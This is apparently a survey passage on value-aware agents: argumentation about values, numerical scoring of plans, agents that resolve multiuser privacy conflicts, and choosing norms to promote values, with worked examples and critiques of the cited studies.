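| Formulating the problem | Would the action have these consequences? Would they achieve the goal? Does the goal promote the value? Are the circumstances, the action, the consequences and the goal each possible? Is the value legitimate? |
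| Establishing the facts | Are the circumstances as described? Will the other agents do their part? |
| Selecting the action | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does a side effect demote this value, or a different one? Does the action also promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

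A traveller who has to be in London at 4.15 might decide to catch the 2.30 train. A critic could object that an earlier train would be safer, or that the trip means missing a friend's wedding. Either objection is an argument that attacks the argument for taking the 2.30, and the traveller's ranking of values determines whether the attack succeeds.

The agent generates these arguments from a diagram of the states the world can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. Each step in the diagram depends on what all the agents do at once, which is why one of the questions concerns the other agents. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a function that labels every step for every value:

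$$\delta: Q \times Q \times V \to \{+, -, =\}$$

*Q* is the set of states, and the labels mean that the step promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. A plus gives the agent an argument for the action and a minus gives it an argument against it.

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version of the classic river puzzle, a farmer finds the solution by comparing values at each step, without planning ahead. The farmer has to take a chicken, a bag of seeds and a dog across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides the farmer. The chicken will eat the seeds, and the dog will eat the chicken, if the farmer leaves them alone together. The farmer ranks keeping the chicken and seeds first, then making progress, then the dog's company. At one point, taking either the seeds or the dog would be progress, so the farmer takes the dog for its company.

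This works partly because the designers counted returning to an earlier position as worse progress than rowing an animal back to the first bank. The trick of the puzzle is seeing that the chicken has to come back, and without a hint like this ranking, an agent that looks only one step ahead can easily get stuck. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended the template to cover longer-term consequences.

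The template can also handle missing information. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2006), in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, returned to Hal, who this time does not know whether Carla can afford more insulin. The values are life and freedom, where freedom means having money to act with. Life ranks above freedom, and neither person's interests outrank the other's. If Hal has money, he should take the insulin and pay, because this is acceptable whatever Carla's finances are. If he has none, taking it is right if Carla can buy more and wrong if she cannot. Since Hal does not know which is true, Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "morally excusable", because forbidding it would require him to die for what might only be Carla's money.

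*Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, extends the BDI architecture with functions that represent values, so that an agent can settle value conflicts by argument.

### Scoring plans in a BDI agent

Cranefield and colleagues took a numerical approach. Their agent is a simplified care robot that has to provide a meal for an older person. It can heat a frozen meal, make toast, or get pizza from either a local shop or a cheaper multinational company. The programmer annotates the plans with their effects on four values: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Eating pizza, for example, reduces health by 5, while walking to the local shop adds 4.

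The robot adds up the effects over the whole course of action, from choosing the food to fetching and eating it. This is necessary because an early choice restricts later ones. If the user wants pizza, the health value can still affect whether they walk or drive to get it. When the effects depend on something unknown, such as the weather, the robot averages the possible effects, weighted by their probability.

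Each value *v* has a target *T(v)* and a current level of satisfaction *S(v)*. Satisfaction falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The importance of the value at that moment is

$$CI(v) = sal(v,g) \times \big(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\big)^2$$

Here *sal(v, g)* is the salience of the value, or its relevance to the current goal *g*. The robot chooses the course of action that minimizes the sum of these numbers. A value at or above its target adds nothing. Because the formula squares the shortfall, a value 80 points short adds 6,400 and one 20 points short adds 400, so the robot gives priority to values it has neglected.

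The next table applies the formula to two situations, with all targets at 100 and equal salience. In the first, from the paper, desire is at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The second is hypothetical: the same user has had a run of dull meals, with desire at 40 and the other three values at 90. Lower scores are better.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Score, first situation | Score, after dull meals |
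|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 | 2,789 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 | 3,546 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 | 2,671 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 | 2,450 |

In the first situation, the agent ranks the frozen meal first and the multinational's pizza last. After the dull meals, it ranks the pizza first. The user's targets are the same in both situations, and only the recent past differs.

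Cranefield and colleagues report instead that their solver chose the local pizza in the first situation. This cannot be right for the numbers they print. The frozen meal is better than the local pizza for health, wealth and sustainability, and it is worse only for desire, which is already above its target and so adds nothing to the score. The local pizza is the best choice if the same four numbers are in another order (desire 20, health 80, wealth 110, sustainability 50), so a mix-up may explain the discrepancy.

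The rest of the evaluation is small. With all four values equally important, the solver chose the frozen meal. It chose the multinational's pizza when wealth was somewhat more important and sustainability did not count, and toast when wealth overrode everything else. The solver took about 0.23 seconds on a problem with 194 variables and 370 constraints, which is fast enough for one meal. No users took part. The robot never chose meals over several days, so the most interesting feature, the gradual loss of satisfaction, went untested. Cranefield and colleagues also did not specify how quickly this loss should happen.

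The method is still a standard reference. In 2025, Osman cited it and a 2013 simulation by Di Tosto and Dignum as examples of research on how individual agents make decisions. Cranefield and colleagues got the idea of comparing a value's current state with its target from that simulation.

### Judging one's own acts and other agents'

The examples of Hal and the care robot both concern what one agent should do. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier wanted agents that could also judge each other. Their approach separates the good from the right. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) explain in *Models for ethical autonomous agents* that a theory of the good consists of moral rules and values, such as "Lying is evil". An agent uses a theory of the right to reconcile these with the situation and find an acceptable action. For example,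 stealing is bad, but some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may steal an apple.

The agent reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. It assesses the situation and forms beliefs and desires.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which are desirable.
3. It uses its values and moral rules to work out which actions are moral or immoral.
4. It applies its ethical principles, which it ranks by preference, to decide which actions are right.

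In *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier built BDI agents that trade financial assets according to the moral preferences of the people they represent. Under one of the paper's principles, an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. Suppose an agent expects shares in a mining company and a bakery to rise. It can afford both and wants both, but its owner values the environment and has a rule against investing in polluters. Buying the mining shares is immoral under that rule, so it is not right. Buying the bakery shares is right because no rule concerns bakeries. A stricter principle might require an action to be positively moral, which would rule out buying the bakery shares too.

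To judge another agent, the trader runs the same process on that agent's action. Boissier and colleagues distinguish two checks: whether the other agent follows its own ethics, and whether those ethics match the trader's. An agent whose owner does not mind pollution may buy the mining shares and pass the first check but fail the second. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use such judgements to build an image of how ethically the others behave, which can guide cooperation.

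These images are only as accurate as the information behind them. A trader can see that someone bought mining shares, but not whether the buyer knew about the pollution. The choice of principles matters just as much. An agent that considers stealing immoral, and whose only principle is the one about possible, desired and not immoral actions, would have to leave Hal without insulin. To avoid this, it would need another principle that permits theft in an emergency and ranks higher.

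### Rankings or weights?

A strict ranking of values ignores how much an action affects each one, as with the agent that would ask Ben to drive to the hospital even if he lived two hours away. In value-based argumentation, an objection based on a lower-ranked value fails however large the loss. Each objection is also judged separately, so if life ranks above property, ten objections based on property all fail against one argument based on life. People may want this when a life is at stake, but it is absurd for most everyday decisions.

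Weights take amounts into account, but all the values then need a common scale, and a weight has no meaning until someone has fixed the units. If an engineer measures the care robot's wealth value in units a third of the size, the target becomes 300, the current level becomes 240, and the frozen meal costs 21 instead of 7. The user is no richer or poorer, but with the other numbers from the first situation unchanged, the frozen meal now scores 12,386 and the toast 11,169, so the robot serves toast. Dividing the salience of wealth by nine would restore the original choice.

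A ranking needs no units, so it is safer when values have little in common or when people have only said which one matters more. Weights usually make more sense when the effects are measurable and the stakes are moderate. An agent can combine strict priority with weights by discarding forbidden actions, such as lying, before scoring the rest. Cointe's principle similarly rejects immoral actions however much the agent desires them.

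Researchers are still developing the weighted approach. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-Based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, in the same 2025 volume as Osman's paper on value awareness, uses agents, values and weights. It describes actions in STRIPS, a long-established planning notation that lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes.

### Rules, consequences and virtues

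Choosing a mechanism partly means choosing an ethical theory. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2020) compares three such theories as designs for agents: consequentialism; deontology, in which an agent follows rules whatever the results; and virtue ethics, in which it acts as a person of good character would. In all three, the designer does the moral thinking and the agent only has to behave well.

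The comparison uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can work, which builds up food, or play, which is more pleasant. An agent that played has no food in winter and dies unless a worker gives it some. The worker has a surplus and can either share it or feast on it.

A consequentialist agent needs a function that scores outcomes and a way to search through them, as a chess program does. Bench-Capon considers an agent choosing between work and play. If pleasure is the only value, playing looks best at first, but everyone dies if everyone plays. Adding life as a value does not settle the choice, because someone may prefer a short, merry life. Bench-Capon therefore uses Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food before self-fulfilment, to argue that the agent should work.

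The deontological version is the easiest to build. The designer prohibits playing in summer, and also prohibits giving food to those who played, since the first rule would fail if nobody enforced it. The program then removes the prohibited actions from the agent's options. This works well in an online auction, where the designer can foresee every situation. It works badly on a road, where an agent may have to cross into the wrong lane to avoid a pedestrian but can't because the rules prohibit it.

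Bench-Capon found few if any existing agents that followed virtue ethics, and so proposed a design for one. The design represents virtues and vices as preferences between needs. For example, putting one's own wish to play above someone else's need for food is selfish. The designer gives the agent a ranking of needs without such vices, and the agent uses it to evaluate arguments in the same way as Hal's audience.

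Suppose the grasshopper has a gun and the designer did not foresee this. The consequentialist ant has no gun in its model, so it makes the wrong choice, refuses to hand over food, and is shot. The deontological ant also refuses and is shot, but by its own standard it did the right thing. The virtue-ethics ant can consider an outside argument, that it will die if it refuses, and decide to give up the food. Bench-Capon acknowledges that this openness also exposes the ant to lies and threats, so it has to judge whether the grasshopper is bluffing.

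Bench-Capon concludes that rules suit small systems in which the designer can foresee everything, consequentialism suits larger but still well-defined problems, and virtue ethics suits open-ended situations where other agents may know more. The advice about rules is convincing. The case for virtue ethics is weaker, because the virtue-ethics ant survives by accepting new information, and a consequentialist ant could do the same if its designer let it add the gun to its model. Bench-Capon also concedes that the virtue-ethics design is somewhat like consequentialism. The paper compares the three designs only by reasoning about imagined cases and does not test them on the same task.

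### Explaining the choice

Bench-Capon also prefers argumentation because it lets an agent explain its mistakes. For example, a chess program playing for a team might have to choose between forcing a draw and playing on, which would lose the game unless its opponent made a mistake. The team needs a win, but the program takes the draw. A deontological program could only report that it had followed its rules, and a consequentialist one that it had maximised its expected score. A program that used arguments would have a record of the argument for playing on and the preference that defeated it. If it had selfishly put its own results above the team's, the record would show this.

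In Hal's case, the explanation would be that he took the insulin to save his life, that this infringed Carla's property rights, and that the objection failed because life ranks above property. Someone who disagrees can see which ranking to dispute.

The care robot could report that it chose the frozen meal because sustainability was 80 points below its target and health was 50 points below. This explanation would be accurate but harder to check, because the decision depends on four squared shortfalls and on effects that a programmer estimated. Cranefield and colleagues say a main advantage of using values is that decisions are easier to explain, but they leave how to generate the explanations to future work.

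An agent built on the model of Cointe and colleagues could identify the step at which it rejected an action. The trader could say that it was able to buy the mining shares and wanted to, but that its owner's rule about polluters made the purchase immoral. It could also use the same terms to explain why it distrusts another trader. Bench-Capon expects people to find explanations in terms of values easier to understand than ones in terms of utility. This is plausible, but the comparison includes no study in which users judged the explanations.

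## What does an agent do when its choice affects other people's values?

The care robot's choice of dinner mattered only to its user. An agent that posts a group photograph for its user also exposes everyone else in the picture, and some of them may value privacy more than the user does. On most social networks, the person who uploads a photograph decides who can see it. Mosca and Such (2021) point out in *ELVIRA* that the others can only untag themselves or take similar steps afterwards, when the wrong people may already have seen it. They call a disagreement over the audience a multiuser privacy conflict. Most users of social networks have experienced one, usually because the uploader could not easily tell what the others wanted rather than out of malice.

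Researchers often use shared photographs and locations to test agents that consider other people's values. There are only a few options, such as sharing with everyone, with friends or with nobody, and people can easily say which they prefer.

### Frank, Harold and a fair compromise

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal agent that has one primary user but also considers anyone else its action affects. The agent has information about the context (the place, the activity and the people present), the norms that apply, its user's goals, and how each person ranks their values in that context. It may break a norm that conflicts with another norm or with people's values.

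In the main example, Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, that he will share his location whenever he is away from home. He meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank enjoys sharing his location and likes the recognition, while Harold cares mostly about privacy and has forbidden Frank to reveal Harold's location publicly. Frank's agent can share their location with everyone, with common friends, or only with Grace.

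The agent first scores how well each option serves four values (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security) for each person. It then applies VIKOR, an established method for decisions with several criteria. For each value *v* of each person, the loss under option *a* is

$$\ell_v(a)=w_v\,\frac{f_v^{*}-f_v(a)}{f_v^{*}-f_v^{-}}$$

Here *f* is the score, *f*\* and *f*⁻ are the best and worst scores that any option achieves for that value, and *w* is the value's weight. If all options score the same on a value, its loss is zero. *S* is the sum of the losses and *R* is the largest of them. The agent combines the two:

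$$Q(a)=k\,\frac{S(a)-S^{*}}{S^{-}-S^{*}}+(1-k)\,\frac{R(a)-R^{*}}{R^{-}-R^{*}}$$

The stars now mark the lowest *S* and *R* among the options, and the minus signs mark the highest. With *k* at 0.5, the total loss and the largest loss count equally. The best option has the lowest *Q*.

| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
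| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The agent shares the location only with Grace. Sharing with everyone would cause the smallest total loss, but most of it would fall on Harold's privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues relate this choice to the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours the arrangement whose worst-off member does best.

The calculation does not quite follow that principle, because *R* is the largest loss on a single value, not to a single person. If the agent shares only with Grace, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. His total loss of 5 is more than the 4 Harold would lose if the agent shared with everyone. An agent that compared people instead of values would therefore share Harold's location with everyone. Many readers will still side with Harold, perhaps because he asked Frank not to reveal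 it. The example supports the argument in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) that reconciling people's values is a normative problem and not merely one of optimisation.

The agent's choice also depends on the weights. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4. If it were 3, sharing with everyone and sharing only with Grace would tie, and if it were 1, the agent would share with everyone. People who set their own weights would therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones.

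To test the method, the researchers asked 58 university students how they would share their location in situations such as studying in a library or being stuck in a hurricane. They then simulated a society of 580 users, each with the preferences of one student, and compared four ways of choosing how to share a location.

| Rule | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
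| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user's preference | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is one divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. Elessar's main advantage is that it roughly halves the worst losses. Its average is only 2% higher than the majority rule's, and in a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, the majority rule had a very slightly higher average. Always choosing the most restrictive option did worst on all three measures, which makes sense because someone stuck in a hurricane usually wants their family to know.

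The researchers set the numerical scores in advance, and the agents knew everyone's preferences. The simulation therefore shows that the rule balances known preferences well, but not that Frank would be happy with the outcome. Protecting the worst-off is only one ethical principle, and Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) combine several in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* because a single principle can give unintuitive results.

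### Recommending an audience for a photograph

Mosca and Such's agent, ELVIRA, recommends who should see a photograph and explains why. Everyone in the photograph has their own ELVIRA agent, and the agents cooperate. Each person describes their preferred audience with two numbers: how many links away a viewer may be in the social network, and how close each of those relationships must be. Kay, who wants to upload a photograph, chooses ⟨3, 6⟩, while Dan prefers ⟨2, 6⟩ and Zoe, the most cautious, prefers ⟨2, 8⟩.

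The agents consider each person's preferred audience and one further compromise. For an unedited photograph, the utility of an audience to one person is

$$u=\sum_{j\in A}\frac{i_j}{d_j}-\sum_{j\in C}\frac{i_j}{d_j}+app\sum_{j\in B}\frac{i_j}{d_j}$$

*A* contains the people the person wanted to include who can see the photograph, *B* those who can see it against the person's wishes, and *C* those the person wanted to include who cannot see it. Viewer *j* has closeness *i* to the person and is at distance *d* from them in the network. A friend with closeness 8 counts for 8, while a friend of a friend with closeness 6 counts for 3. *app* ranges from −1 for someone who hates oversharing to 1 for someone who is happy with it.

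ELVIRA also uses the four broad groups of Schwartz's ten values, and gives each a meaning for photographs. Self-transcendence means making the others happy, and self-enhancement means getting one's own way. Conservation means protecting everyone's privacy. Openness to change means accepting a compromise that nobody asked for, which is a loose reading of a group that includes stimulation and self-direction. A person's top-ranked group counts for 4 points, the next for 3, and so on. The points are positive if the audience promotes the group and negative if the audience demotes it.

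Each agent multiplies its user's utility by that user's value score, and the uploader's agent adds up the products. If an audience gives Zoe a utility of −5 and a value score of −3, the product is +15, so the harm to Zoe counts in favour of that audience. A later version of ELVIRA makes the product negative in such cases.

The uploader's agent then uses the argument template from Atkinson and Bench-Capon to look for objections to the best audience. It checks whether another audience has a higher score, whether one with an equal score promotes better values, and whether anyone would refuse. But it assumes people accept whichever audience has the highest total score, so the last check can never rule that audience out. In practice, the agent picks the audience with the highest score and uses values to break ties, so the arguments are more useful for explaining the choice than for making it.

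In the example, ELVIRA recommends the audience Zoe wanted. It tells Kay what Dan and Zoe wanted, and that her own choice could harm other users, would not make them happy and would not preserve everyone's privacy. It tells Zoe that the recommendation gives her what she wanted and protects everyone's privacy. The explanation for Kay contrasts the recommendation with her own choice because people often want to know why their preferred option was not chosen.

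Mosca and Such simulated 500 conflicts on each of three real portions of Facebook's network, the largest with 4,039 users, but generated the users' preferences and value rankings at random. A method that considered only utility achieved the highest utility, and one that considered only values promoted values best. ELVIRA scored between them on both measures, close to the better method on each. This could be expected of a score that multiplies utility by values, so the simulations are little evidence of whether people would want such a compromise.

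### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

An agent that considers other people may have to break a norm. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* states that a responsible agent should respect norms but deviate from them when following them blindly would lead to a worse outcome. People who see the violation may object, so the agent must be able to justify it.

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) describes simulated agents that explain their norm violations and consider other agents' explanations before punishing them. The resulting norms improved the agents' cohesion and helped them satisfy their goals. The agents' explanations did not involve values.

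In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) added values in a system called Exanna. In their example, Alice wears a mask to the office. Bella doesn't, because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Since both women care about health, Bella mentions only the low risk and keeps her eczema private.

An Exanna agent learns if-then rules from experience. To justify an action, it collects the rules that support it and removes any private fact unrelated to either person's values. The observer's agent adds the remaining facts to its own beliefs and accepts the justification if it would then have acted the same way.

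The example shows that what an agent reveals depends on which facts its designer links to which values. Eczema is a health condition, so a rule that keeps facts related to health could reveal it to Alice. The simulation avoids this problem because it links a dislike of masks to freedom.

Tzeng and colleagues simulated a pandemic with 200 agents. Half of them cared only about health and half only about freedom. The researchers compared Exanna with agents that shared everything they knew and with agents that shared their complete rules.

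| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |

Tzeng and colleagues describe these effects as large, but their measure divides each difference by the variation between repeated runs, which is tiny in a simulation like this. For privacy, the effect size is almost 12,000 when compared with the agents that shared their rules. An increase of two percentage points in acceptance is small in practice. The more useful result is that agents could withhold a quarter of their private information without being believed less often. Part of the higher payoff came from Exanna agents learning to depart from their own goals after receiving more negative reactions at first.

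Institutions, as well as other people, may respond to an agent's choice. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions monitor behaviour, classify the type of disobedience, and choose an enforcement procedure to match.

### How people responded

The students in the Elessar survey gave their preferences but never saw an agent's decision, and no people judged Exanna's justifications. ELVIRA's user study is therefore the best evidence here on whether people would accept such recommendations.

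Mosca and Such recruited 321 people online and analysed the answers of the 233 who passed all the attention checks. They randomly assigned each person to one of four systems: ELVIRA (60 people), a utility-only method (57), a values-only method (60), or an imitation of Facebook in which a randomly chosen uploader decides (56). Everyone saw six photographs with descriptions and chose an audience for each. The program invented preferences for two other people in the picture so that there was a conflict, then showed the system's solution. Participants rated how likely they and, in their view, the others were to accept it.

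Participants accepted ELVIRA's recommendations more readily than those of the utility-only method and the Facebook imitation, but the effects were small. For their own acceptance, the effect sizes were 0.13 and 0.22, where anything below 0.2 conventionally counts as negligible. For the acceptance they expected from the others, the effect sizes were 0.32 and 0.34. Acceptance did not differ significantly between ELVIRA and the values-only method. ELVIRA did better among some groups, such as people aged 46 and over, but Mosca and Such looked for these subgroup differences after seeing the overall result, so the differences need confirmation.

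The result for explanations was stronger. ELVIRA was the only system with a positive average on every satisfaction question, including whether people could understand how it worked. But the other systems gave little or no explanation, so the study does not test Bench-Capon's view that values explain a choice more clearly than utility does.

The participants also had no real relationship with the other people in the photographs. *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (Aydın, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to a real conflict by using participants' own pictures. Participants photographed themselves imitating emojis and rated how willing they were to share each picture. The game then combined one of their pictures with three other people's, as in a video call, and participants bid credits for or against sharing the result. The other three players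 were programs with preset choices, and participants could revise their own choices after seeing what the programs chose.

*Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind* (Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) examined the choices of 40 participants, who each played 16 rounds. Participants mostly followed their own preferences, changing sides in only 52 of the 640 cases. When they did change, it was usually to protect someone's privacy, with 36 of the 52 switching from sharing to not sharing. In another 79 cases, participants kept their choice but raised their bid, and 48 of those bids were against sharing.

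### What an agent has to know about others

Erdogan and colleagues used these findings to design agents that estimate what others want. Each agent first assumes that everyone shares its own preferences. The agents that can learn then update the estimated probability *q* that others will share a given kind of picture:

$$q'=\begin{cases}0.9\,q+0.1 & \text{if another agent chooses to share}\\ 0.9\,q & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

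An estimate of 0.9, for example, falls to 0.81 after one refusal. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, each agent played with three simple agents that ignored other people's preferences. The table gives the average number of rounds in which the group shared a picture against the agent's wishes, or against those of at least one of the others.

| Agent's strategy | Against its own wishes | Against others' wishes |
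|---|---|---|
| Ignore others | 190 | 365 |
| Follow the expected majority, with learning | 246 | 368 |
| Insist on own preference, with learning | 106 | 375 |
| Protect everyone's privacy, without learning | 144 | 274 |
| Protect everyone's privacy, with learning | 110 | 225 |

Knowing what others want did not protect privacy by itself. The agent that learned and followed the majority's preferences had its own privacy violated more often than the agent that ignored everyone. Learning helped others only when the agent also aimed to protect them. The table leaves out people who wanted the picture shared and were disappointed, although Elessar's simulation suggests that such losses can be serious.

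Collecting knowledge of people's values can itself invade their privacy. Frank's agent can protect Harold only if it knows how much Harold cares about privacy compared with pleasure or recognition. ELVIRA tells Kay that Zoe wanted a smaller audience, which Zoe might have preferred to keep to herself. Exanna agents withhold facts from each other, but Tzeng and colleagues assume that each agent already knows what the others value, and their privacy measure does not count this knowledge. Erdogan's agents learn from behaviour, so they need no such disclosure, but they build profiles of people who may never have agreed to it. These profiles may also go out of date. Tzeng and Dignum criticise research that treats privacy as a fixed preference, and some players in the auction game changed their minds as soon as they saw what the others had chosen.

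In *PACCART*, Di Scala and Yolum (2023) require an agent to reveal only as much about its user's preferences as is needed to reach an agreement. They also require it to support different kinds of users equally, help them reach agreement together, and explain why it disclosed something.

Recent tests suggest that agents have difficulty concealing information. *PiSAs* (2026) measures privacy in systems whose agents exchange data between several users to complete tasks. It applies the principle of contextual integrity, that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. No configuration achieved acceptable privacy, and dividing up the system or changing its memory moved the violations without eliminating them. The data were synthetic, and the leaks occurred even though all the users cooperated and nobody was trying to obtain private information.

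## Can the rules of a society be chosen to promote values?

Agents that consider other people's privacy protect those people only if every agent is built to do so. The operator of an online market or social network usually can't ensure this, because other people write the participating agents. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) give this as the main reason to align the norms instead of the agents. Methods that put values inside an agent need full access to its workings, while a platform's host may control only the rules.

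Some rules are impossible to break, as when market software rejects any bid above a limit. People can break other rules, such as tax laws, so these rely on detection and penalties. In both cases, participants can keep their own values. The host must predict what participants will do under a given set of rules, but does not need to know their values.

Researchers choose norms in two ways. Norm selection picks the best subset from a list of complete norms. Norm synthesis starts with norms that have unset numbers, such as a tax rate, and searches for the numbers that best promote a value.

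### Choosing from a list of norms

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an airport border with five candidate norms: everyone may cross freely, everyone must register a passport, everyone must fill in a form, locals must fill in the form, or visitors must fill in the form.

The authority can't adopt all five. Free crossing conflicts with the passport rule and with the form for everyone. The passport rule and the form for everyone are substitutes, since both collect passport information. The form for everyone covers the two narrower form rules, so adding either would be redundant. The authority also can't adopt both narrower rules, because together they amount to the form for everyone. A set of norms without such conflicts or redundancies is "sound".

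Each norm has a rate from −1 to 1 for each value, where 1 means that it fully promotes the value and −1 that it fully demotes it. Free crossing gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the other four norms get the reverse. The authority ranks the values, and the method turns the ranking into numbers by giving each value the sum of the values immediately below it plus a small random amount to prevent ties. A norm's value score *u* is the sum of its rates multiplied by these numbers. The choice then becomes an optimisation problem:

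$$\max_{x}\;\; w_r\frac{\sum_i x_i r_i}{R_{max}}+w_c\Big(y-\frac{\sum_i x_i c_i}{b}\Big)+w_v\frac{\sum_i x_i u_i}{V_{max}}$$

Here *x* is 1 for a norm the authority adopts and 0 for one it rejects. The first term rewards sets that represent many of the candidates, and a general norm also represents the narrower ones it covers (*r*). The second term penalises cost (*c*) relative to the budget *b*, with *y* equal to 1 if the authority adopts any norm. The third rewards value support. The weights *w* add up to 1, and *R*max and *V*max put the terms on a common scale. The constraint $x_i+x_j\leq 1$ prevents the authority from adopting both norms in any conflicting or redundant pair.

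Serramia and colleagues work through the example with free movement ranked above safety and with values as the only criterion. They report two equally good solutions: free crossing with a form for locals, and free crossing with a form for visitors. Their rates don't support this result. If free movement counts for 2 and safety for 1, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and every other norm scores 1 − 2 = −1. Free crossing alone is therefore best, and adding a form lowers the total to 0. The reported solutions are correct only if norms never demote values. They are also strange, because they let everyone cross without formalities but still require one group to fill in a form.

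The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but a standard solver performed well in practice. Serramia and colleagues generated 27,000 problems without values, and the hardest kinds took about 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000 on a desktop processor. Conflicts between norms made a problem harder, while general norms made it easier, because adopting a general norm eliminates all the narrower norms beneath it. The researchers then added values to the hardest kind of problem, and the table shows the median times in seconds.

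| | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199 |
| Values linked to norms at random | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227 |
| 20% of norms support the most preferred values | 1.67 | 6.37 | 191 |

Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for a French website where citizens propose laws, which had collected 1,411 proposals by November 2017. A solver could handle that many in seconds, but someone would first have to find the conflicts among almost a million pairs of proposals and rate every proposal for every value. The experiments avoided this work by using generated norms and relations and setting every rating to 1, so they measured speed but not the quality of the chosen norms.

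Researchers have since found a way to calculate the rates from judgements about actions. They ask how praiseworthy it is, with respect to a value, to perform an action and to skip it, each from −1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores, a prohibition demotes it by the same amount, and a permission promotes it by a fraction of that amount. If cleaning up rubbish scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4.

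When applied to answers from the European Values Study, this calculation produced rules that would permit divorce and adoption by same-sex couples in Sweden and the Czech Republic. It produced rules prohibiting both in Albania, because religious and non-religious respondents there both judged the two actions negatively on average. These prohibitions would still seriously harm the couples concerned. Aligning rules with the values most people hold does not protect minorities from those values, so a designer who wants to guarantee certain rights has to add them as constraints.

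### Ranking sets of norms without numbers

In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) criticise the 2018 method for turning a ranking of values into numbers that nobody supplied. They also find that it favours values that happen to have many norms.

Their new border example has seven candidate norms. One permits free crossing. The others require an ID card, a passport, a security check, a customs form from everyone, a customs form from foreigners, or a customs form from locals. If free movement counts for 2 and safety for 1, three safety norms together score 3 and beat free crossing's 2, although the authority put free movement first. This criticism depends on the assumption that norms only promote values. With the demotion rates from the 2018 example, each safety norm would score −1 and free crossing would win.

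The qualitative method needs only the ranking of values and a list of which norms promote which value. It has three steps:

1. It ranks the groups of norms in the same order as the values they promote. Here the group that contains only free crossing comes before the group of six safety norms.
2. It ranks individual norms by counting how often each appears in the first group, the second group and so on. Free crossing gets (1, 0) and every safety norm gets (0, 1). Comparing the first numbers first, as a dictionary compares letters, puts free crossing on top.
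3. It ranks whole sets by counting how many norms each contains from the top class, the next class and so on. Free crossing alone gets (1, 0), while the ID card, security check and general customs form together get (0, 3). Free crossing wins again because 1 is greater than 0 in the first position.

Seven norms form 128 possible sets, and the number doubles with every extra norm. To avoid listing every set, Serramia and colleagues give each norm a weight one greater than the total weight of all norms in lower classes. The six safety norms weigh 1 each, so the free crossing norm weighs 7 and no combination of safety norms can outweigh it. Serramia and colleagues prove that maximising the total weight gives the same answer as the full ranking.

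They report no solving times, and the weights could cause rounding errors in large problems. With ten classes of 100 norms, a norm in the top class would weigh 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸, while standard solvers calculate with about 16 digits. A programmer could avoid this by optimising one class at a time.

The method also fails to distinguish some sets of norms that differ in important ways. If safety comes first, Serramia and colleagues give two best sets, each with a security check, a customs form for everyone, and either an ID card or a passport. By their own ranking, four more sets tie with these, because a customs form for foreigners only or for locals only also counts as one safety norm. The method therefore ranks treating everyone alike no higher than requiring the form only from foreigners. An authority that cares about this difference would have to include equality among the values, or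 reward general norms as the 2018 method does.

### Judging norms by their results

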